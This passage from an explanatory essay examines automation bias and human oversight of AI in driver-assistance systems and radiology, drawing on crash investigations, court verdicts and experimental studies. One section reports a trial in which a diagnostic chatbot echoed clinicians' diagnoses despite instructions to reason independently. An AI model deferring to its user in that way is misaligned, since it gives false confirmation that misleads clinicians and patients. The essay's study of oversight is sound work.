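The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to have driver monitoring in its new cars add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and give warnings sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding. Drivers could switch the braking off and set the speed control up to 20 mph over the limit. In three other recommendations, the NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require better driver monitoring, recording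 of what Level 2 systems do before a crash, and automatic notice to the manufacturer when a crash happens. In the last, it asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing such systems.

Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's statement is consistent with the NTSB's complaint, which was about BlueCruise's design. The system can work as designed and still classify a driver as attentive when he has looked at the road for one second in five.

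### The Tesla crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police a driver-assistance feature was on, according to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*. Tesla's head of self-driving said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

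The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supports parts of both accounts. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but before the crash he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. His statement that the system was on was partly right, but it left out his use of the accelerator, the most important fact in determining who was controlling the car's speed.

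The data do not show why he pressed the pedal, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. According to the headline of Condon (2026), *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, investigators found that a human had been steering. The preliminary report describes what the driver did with the accelerator but does not mention the steering wheel. By 2 July, almost two weeks before that report came out, police had arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge (ABC News, *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman*, 2026).

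### Tempe and the Benavides verdict

The NTSB investigates the causes of crashes and leaves legal liability to prosecutors and juries, who have divided the blame between person and company in very different ways.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Vasquez told investigators she had been looking at the system's display. Records showed her phone had been streaming a television programme, and video from inside the car showed her looking down until about a second before impact.

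Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and criticised Uber for doing little to prevent complacency among its safety drivers. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, but the jury ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive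 damages.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla's appeal in federal court, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that such large punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

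The verdict shows that proof of a driver's mistake does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. The jury could hold McGee mainly responsible for looking away and still blame Tesla for how it designed or promoted Autopilot. So the accelerator data from Katy may not settle every legal question about that crash.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Lawsuits over radiologists who overruled AI are still too rare to show a pattern, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, that an AI had also found nothing, or that an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had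 disagreed. Some were also told how often the AI made the relevant kind of mistake. The table shows the share who sided with the patient suing the radiologist.

| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and it rarely misses disease | 34.0% | 56.4% |
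| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality, but its flags are often wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI than when no AI was used, by 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the lung cancer case. Agreeing with a mistaken AI reduced blame by a statistically significant amount only in the brain bleed case, and only when participants knew that the AI rarely missed disease. Telling participants that many of the AI's flags were false removed the extra blame for disagreeing with it in the brain bleed case, but made no significant difference in the lung cancer case.

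Jurors would need this information about false flags to judge a radiologist fairly. In the screening example used earlier, only about one flag in twelve was a cancer, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right, but jurors hear only about cases in which the dismissed flag was a cancer.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor in the same way. Following an AI's advice may therefore be legally safest when it recommends standard care.

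Unlike jurors in a trial, participants in both experiments read a short description of the case, heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss it with one another. The differences between the groups are more reliable than the percentages, which would probably change with different lawyers or a more sympathetic patient.

### How expected blame could affect checking

Suppose a radiologist wants only to avoid blame. Let *p* be the chance that a flag marks a real cancer, *M* the blame she expects if she overrules the flag and misses a cancer, and *F* the blame she expects if she recalls a healthy woman. Accepting the flag is safer for her when

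p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means when *p* is greater than F / (F + M). If she expects 20 times as much blame for a missed cancer as for an unnecessary recall, she should accept any flag with more than a 4.8% chance of being right. One flag in twelve is 8.3%, so she would accept the typical flag without needing to look at it.

Accepting a flag at such odds can be good medicine, because a missed cancer also harms a patient far more than an unnecessary recall does. But the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI distorts the decision. In the brain bleed case, the AI's flag raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by about 30%, from 56.3% to 72.9%. If *M* rises by the same proportion, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 3.7%, and she would recall women whose chance of cancer is between those two figures only because the flag would look bad in court.

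That is a small change, and it comes from a model with invented numbers. Doctors may fear lawsuits more than the odds justify, which would make the effect larger. But fear of blame doesn't make radiologists accept every alert, since they rejected just over half of the safety net's alerts in the German screening study.

A radiologist who overrules an AI flag can also protect herself by writing down a good reason. If Altay and Mercier are right about rationalisation, she could look for that reason after she has decided, because she is thinking of a lawyer reading the report. She has much less need to explain why she agreed with the software. If hospitals ask for reasons only when doctors override AI, they will collect almost no explanations of why doctors agreed with it. None of the mock-juror experiments tested how doctors respond to the risk of being sued, so these effects are predictions.

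### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that in both cases attention focused on the operators' mistakes rather than on the systems that had made those mistakes likely.

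The Tempe crash fits the description well. Uber designed the system and decided how to supervise its safety drivers, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The Benavides verdict fits less well because the jury, although it put most of the fault on McGee, also made Tesla pay $243 million.

The main argument against Elish's view is that these people had accepted a duty to watch. Vasquez was paid to do it. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." A radiologist is trained, licensed and paid to make the final decision. If people could shift responsibility to the machine whenever it failed, they would have less reason to check it. The argument is most convincing for the Philadelphia crash, because the driver had been drinking and was travelling 27 mph over the limit, which would have deserved blame in a car with no automation.

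However, accepting a duty justifies blame only to the extent that the person can carry it out. Bainbridge doubted that even motivated people could watch a reliable system for long, and more than a quarter of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study hit an obstacle after being told in a lesson or manual to supervise the car. A company that knows this and still relies on human supervision has made a foreseeable mistake of its own. Blame also depends on what the person knew when accepting the duty. A BlueCruise driver could agree to supervise the car without learning that it did not respond to stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph.

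A driver's promise to watch the road may reduce what the manufacturer owes that driver. It is a much weaker reason to reduce what the manufacturer owes Herzberg, Benavides Leon or the man in the Honda, who died and had made no such promise. Finding a company at fault also does not have to excuse the driver, because blame is not a fixed quantity. In its report, the NTSB names the Ford drivers' failures as the probable causes and still calls on Ford and the regulators to change their practices.

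### Only the failures

In all its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, the NTSB had also found inattention that stemmed from overreliance. This is limited evidence of how drivers usually respond, because if the driver brakes when the car fails to, there is usually no crash to investigate. Investigations of such crashes will therefore nearly always find a driver who did not respond in time, even if most drivers respond well.

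Researchers would also need to know how common a habit is on drives that end safely to measure how much it adds to the risk. Some of the Volvo commuters filmed in Boston spent a third of their driving time on other activities without crashing. The San Antonio driver's pattern of glances may be a common one that was fatal in his case because a Honda had stopped in his lane.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. One protection against hindsight is to check what other people did at the time. In San Antonio, the driver ahead avoided the Honda, which supports the finding that an attentive person could have done so. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead avoided the stopped cars but crashed into the barriers, so the evidence that an attentive driver would have escaped is less clear. Hardly anyone expects a stationary car on a fast road late at night,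 and the NTSB also cites a laboratory study of how often people miss rare hazards. Participants watched very short clips of driving, and when only 1% of the clips contained a sudden hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards.

A driver's account can also become more definite when it is retold. According to the factual part of the BlueCruise report, the San Antonio driver told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen, but the analysis says he "reported frequently glancing" at it. He may have said more in the interviews than the factual part summarises, and the gaze data do show frequent glances. But someone who read only the analysis would think he had admitted much more than the factual part describes.

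The cars' records also have gaps. The main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash. In Philadelphia it kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, too little to show when the car ahead had swerved. Without Ford's help, police could not have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

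Gaps in crash data affect which crashes become known. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes to the federal regulator, about 85% of all those reported, and Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically, whereas Ford's system was not designed to detect such crashes. The NTSB concluded that many Level 2 crashes probably go unreported.

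Investigators would have even less evidence after a missed cancer. The scan and the software's marks may survive, but ordinary reading rooms do not track radiologists' eyes. A court trying to establish whether a radiologist examined or ignored a mark would depend largely on her report and her memory, and she would give her account after learning that the patient had cancer.

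## Tests of ways to improve checking

Researchers have tried to help people catch AI errors, mostly by changing what people know about the system or when they see its answer. Explanations have had mixed results, and a 20-hour course did not stop planted errors from misleading the doctors in the ChatGPT trial. Some researchers would prefer that people not check certain cases.

### Warnings and traffic lights

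The simplest remedy is to remind people that the software makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this on students and online volunteers. Participants imagined they were clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled the first 60 samples and got ten wrong, and those ten all had the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

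In the first of three experiments, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. In the other two, the warning said only that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
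|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no detectable difference while the AI was on, although warned participants did better afterwards. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the error rate rather than the accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" wordings could be due to chance.

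In the first experiment, participants who saw no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they still made the most errors. A general warning makes every output look a little less reliable, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check.

The volunteers also had little to lose by distrusting the AI, because they could do the task almost perfectly without it. If a radiologist's software is more accurate than she is, a warning that makes her follow the software less could make her less accurate. The tasks in these experiments were too easy to reveal such a loss of accuracy.

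Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a cue that varied from case to case in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation.

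The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the traffic light would have worked without the accuracy figure.

The researchers averaged ratings from three language models. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one rater was apparently the model that had given the advice. Under the registered plan, the light was red when the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only when the average was 100%.

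Doctors still made the diagnosis, but AI models did part of the checking by picking out the recommendations that most needed a second look. This works only if the models rating the recommendations don't share the AI adviser's mistakes. If all the models make the same mistake, the wrong recommendation is rated green and the doctor has one more reason to accept it. Models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves. No group in the trial relied on the ratings alone, so the trial didn't measure how much the doctors added to them.

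### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's should be harder to mislead. Psychologists class this as cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgement to make the person think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds of cognitive forcing in an online experiment with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

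| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it, so people seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

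The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the benefit may have come from the extra time or effort rather than from committing to an answer. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best stopped them from following wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right from 2% to 11% among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

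In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the effect of having specialists answer before they see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. It showed a percentage for each finding, with a red flag if the percentage was 60% or more. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's output.

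Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Borderline cases suggest that the flag itself caused the difference. The AI flagged findings it rated at 60% to 65% but not those it rated at 55% to 59%, although the two groups were almost equally strong. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48% of the flagged group and 20% of the unflagged group, compared with 40% and 25% for those who answered first. The smaller gap among those who answered first probably reflects real differences between the findings, because these radiologists hardly ever changed an answer after seeing a flag.

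The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Answering first protected them from the AI's mistakes largely by leading them to ignore it. Their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw the output from the start and 94% for the AI alone. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree about the right answer, those who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). There were too few radiologists to be confident in any of these differences in accuracy.

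Radiologists in the German screening study were much more willing to revise a first answer. They accepted 48% of the alerts that appeared after they had judged a mammogram unsuspicious. Those alerts affected fewer than one mammogram in 100 and pointed to a place in the image, whereas the veterinary radiologists had 33 percentages to compare with their answers on every X-ray. Answering first may work better when the software then interrupts rarely and gives the doctor something specific to look at. In Pesapane's experiment, however, answering first barely reduced how often radiologists ended up with the AI's altered category.

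Recording a first answer also makes it possible to ask why a doctor changed it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked this of radiology trainees reading mammograms. When they changed a BI-RADS category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, some said they trusted it more than themselves, and others gave a different or unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. These are self-reports, but they show that people will admit to deferring to the AI when a form lists that as an answer.

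If an AI can read what a clinician wrote, each needs to form an opinion independently of the other. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested a chatbot with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. When the clinician went first, the AI often repeated the clinician's ideas despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

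A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. One precaution is to have the AI finish its analysis before it sees the clinician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instructs a chatbot to ask whether the clinician wants to share an assessment, and to analyse the case alone if the answer is no.

The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) objects that independent readings and delayed outputs use up the time that AI could save. Fogliato and colleagues found no delay, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but both groups had to examine every image in full. If a hospital bought software so that its radiologists could read less, requiring them to judge first would remove that saving.

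Whether the benefits of a checking method outweigh its drawbacks depends partly on how the software fails. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a test at Duke University of a tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It helped expert radiologists find these faint spots but often flagged harmless blurs too. The Duke team advised radiologists to read each scan carefully first and then use the tool as a second opinion.

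### Evidence without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the problem, because people fixate on it or dismiss it. He proposes evaluative AI, which gives no recommendation. The doctor suggests a diagnosis, and the software presents the evidence for and against it and any alternatives she wants to consider.

A radiologist who suspected a mass would see both the evidence for a mass and the evidence for overlapping tissue, whereas ordinary explanations tend to support only the software's answer. Seeing both could make rationalisation harder, since the evidence against her idea would be on the screen even if she didn't look for it.

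In screening, evaluative AI can't help a radiologist find a tumour she has overlooked, because she has no hypothesis for the software to assess. If the software showed her evidence about a patch she had not mentioned, it would in effect be giving her a recommendation. Miller proposes the method for important decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time for exploring options, but the breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had less than three minutes per patient.

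Miller's paper argues for the idea but doesn't test it. He reports that when he described both kinds of adviser at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred the one that gives a verdict. But participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study disliked the designs that made them think, so the audience's preference is weak evidence of what doctors would use.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested software that gave a diagnosis and showed four other X-rays in which doctors had confirmed the same disease, so that the user could compare them with the patient's. Sixty-nine doctors, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 chest X-rays. The AI was right on two-thirds of them.

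| What doctors saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four comparison X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The comparison X-rays did not help doctors catch errors. When the AI was right, accuracy was five points higher with the comparison X-rays than with a diagnosis alone, but that gain is uncertain because each figure has a margin of about 12 points either way. The paper gives the method's overall accuracy as 70%, but that matches the result for correct advice, and the average over all the X-rays was about 55%.

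Wrong advice did no measurable harm in this study, unlike in most of the experiments with planted errors. The study used a real program's mistakes, and doctors without AI were right on only 24% of the same X-rays, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

The four X-rays also showed only the disease that the AI had named. If the AI wrongly diagnosed a mass, the doctor saw four real masses and nothing that looked like the patient's true condition. Also showing examples of the most likely alternative would be closer to Miller's proposal and would give the doctor a way to reject the diagnosis.

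### Keeping drivers involved

Drivers can't make a judgment before the AI does, as radiologists can, because the car is already acting. Carmakers instead try to keep drivers attentive, for example with a camera that tracks their gaze. Drivers can't get past a camera by nudging the steering wheel, as they could with the sensor in the Tesla study.

Drivers can still get round the camera without meaning to, as the San Antonio driver did with glances of a fraction of a second. Having the car add up such glances, as the NTSB recommends, would prevent this. But the camera measures only where drivers look, which is the first stage of a takeover. Most of the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track study had their eyes on the road, so better monitoring of their gaze would not have helped them. More sensitive monitoring would also produce more needless warnings, which drivers learn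 to silence.

Another remedy is to let the driver steer a little without switching the system off. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on while the driver moves the car within its lane. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop centring the car when the driver steers. Tesla drivers then have to switch the system on again, while Super Cruise can resume by itself once the car is centred again.

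IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation in four makes of car. They watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one video, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners whose systems allow shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would pass it hands-free, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving.

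Each side of the comparison included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that required hands on the wheel, which makes the comparison fairer. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers intervene less if they have to reactivate the system each time. Shared steering would then make small corrections easier. Most owners believed that their system allowed shared steering, including many whose system did not, so the effect probably comes from habit rather than from reading the manual.

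All of this is self-reported, and people who choose a Ford or a Nissan may differ from those who choose a Tesla or a GM car. Owners of shared-steering systems were also 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side on an empty road, a bigger difference than in either video with the pickup, so they may just like steering more. Keeping a hand on the wheel is also not enough to prevent a crash, since some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study were holding it when they crashed.

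### Dividing the work

If people are bad at combining a machine's judgement with their own, it might be better to give the person and the machine separate work. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Their reasons included automation neglect and automation bias among radiologists who work with AI.

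They described three arrangements. In the first, an AI gathers the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI then drafts the report. The radiologist takes part in every diagnosis under both. In the third, which they call case allocation, the AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Rajpurkar expects hospitals to mix the arrangements, perhaps using one for chest X-rays at night and another for teaching. He co-founded a company that sells radiology AI, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals divide the work.

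Screening programmes have tried replacing only one of two readers with software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which this halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers. But the number of cases that went to arbitration rose by 38%, so resolving disagreements offset some of the saved work. In another evaluation, total human readings fell by 41% and arbitration rose by 11%.

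In the cohort study, final accuracy was lower when the software read first than when a human did (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the software flagged too many healthy women at the chosen threshold. But when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from the software rather than a colleague.

Driverless cars also use case allocation. A Level 4 car drives itself only on the streets and in the weather it can handle, and human drivers do the rest. Level 3 systems are meant to divide a single journey between car and driver. This is harder because the driver has to be ready within seconds when the car reaches its limit, whereas a scan that the software leaves unread can wait in a queue.

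### Whether to remove the checker

A person who checks a machine can spoil its right answers as well as correct its wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, *k* the share of those that the checker corrects, and *r* the share of right answers that the checker changes for the worse. The checker raises accuracy only if

k × e > r × (1 − e)

Suppose that the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the checker corrects half of its errors. To reduce the total number of errors, she must change fewer than 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to 0.5%. A software update that makes the machine more accurate could therefore make a useful checker harmful, even if she works the same way as before.

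The radiologists who looked for prostate cancer failed this test, because they were less accurate after seeing the AI's verdict than the AI was alone. The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI got better results when they were better than the AI and worse results when the AI was better. It reports that the analysis treats radiology as an exception, because AI alone had not reliably beaten doctors there.

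The inequality weights all mistakes equally, but in medicine some mistakes do more harm than others. In the German screening study, radiologists found 20 cancers by overriding the software's "normal" tag, among 154,891 examinations with that tag. That is one cancer for roughly every 7,700 examinations, or about 70 hours of radiologists' time if two of them each spend the median 16 seconds per examination. They also recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer found.

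The case for removing the checker is that radiologists could spend those 70 hours on difficult mammograms, where they might find more than one cancer. Nobody would claim to supervise decisions they barely look at. A hospital or company that let software decide alone would also find it harder to blame a doctor.

One reason to keep a radiologist who reads every case is that those 20 women's cancers would otherwise have gone undetected until a later screening or until symptoms appeared. Case allocation also relies on the software to flag the cases it can't handle, but it won't flag a cancer it has classified as normal with high confidence. If the software's performance drops after a clinic buys a new scanner, a radiologist who reads every case might notice. A clinic without one would have to check random samples and follow up its patients, as the Swedish trial did.

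The same choice exists for cars. In the earlier formula for collisions, removing the driver sets the share of errors caught to zero, so the car's own error rate has to be low enough by itself. Waymo's record suggests this is possible where it operates. This doesn't show that a Level 2 car would be safe without its driver, since nobody knows how many collisions those drivers prevent.

### Rules that require a person

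Lawmakers have mostly chosen to keep people checking AI outputs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, which include much medical imaging software, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to remain aware of. As passed in 2024, the Act set August 2027 as the date when these requirements would start to apply to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028.

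Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from the FDA's device rules if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA guidance explains how companies can meet that condition. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely mainly on the recommendation itself.

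UN Regulation 171, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires Level 2 driving systems to monitor whether drivers are engaged and warn them if they aren't. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation in April, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). The authority kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't examine its evidence that ordinary drivers can supervise the system.

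Popa also describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane in the United States with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash in its reports to the regulator, so outsiders cannot judge whether the drivers had a chance to correct the car.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the best-known objection to such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that the rules assume people can reliably catch a system's errors, but that they mostly can't. Requiring oversight anyway, in his view, gives the public false reassurance, makes flawed systems easier to adopt, and shifts responsibility from the institutions that chose the system to the people who operate it. Green wrote about government decisions,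 but the experiments in which clinicians received wrong advice and cars failed to brake for obstacles support his premise in medical imaging and driving too.

One reply is that "mostly lack" is too sweeping. The German radiologists caught some cancers that the software had missed, and the readers in the cohort study corrected many of its false alarms. A person in charge can also switch off a system that has plainly broken down or report a pattern of mistakes. Article 14 puts its main duty on the company that designs the system, which addresses part of Green's complaint about shifted responsibility.

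The reply is weaker where the rules rely on people's awareness. Participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment knew that the AI could be biased, but followed its errors about as often as participants who hadn't been warned. Vicente and Matute also point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision or say what skills it requires.

Green instead proposed requiring institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. For imaging software, a regulator could ask for a trial that measures how many of the software's errors doctors catch and how many of its correct answers they overturn. Carmakers could run a test like Victor and colleagues', with ordinary owners and an obstacle that the car doesn't detect. Such trials would be expensive, and companies would have to repeat them as their software changed.
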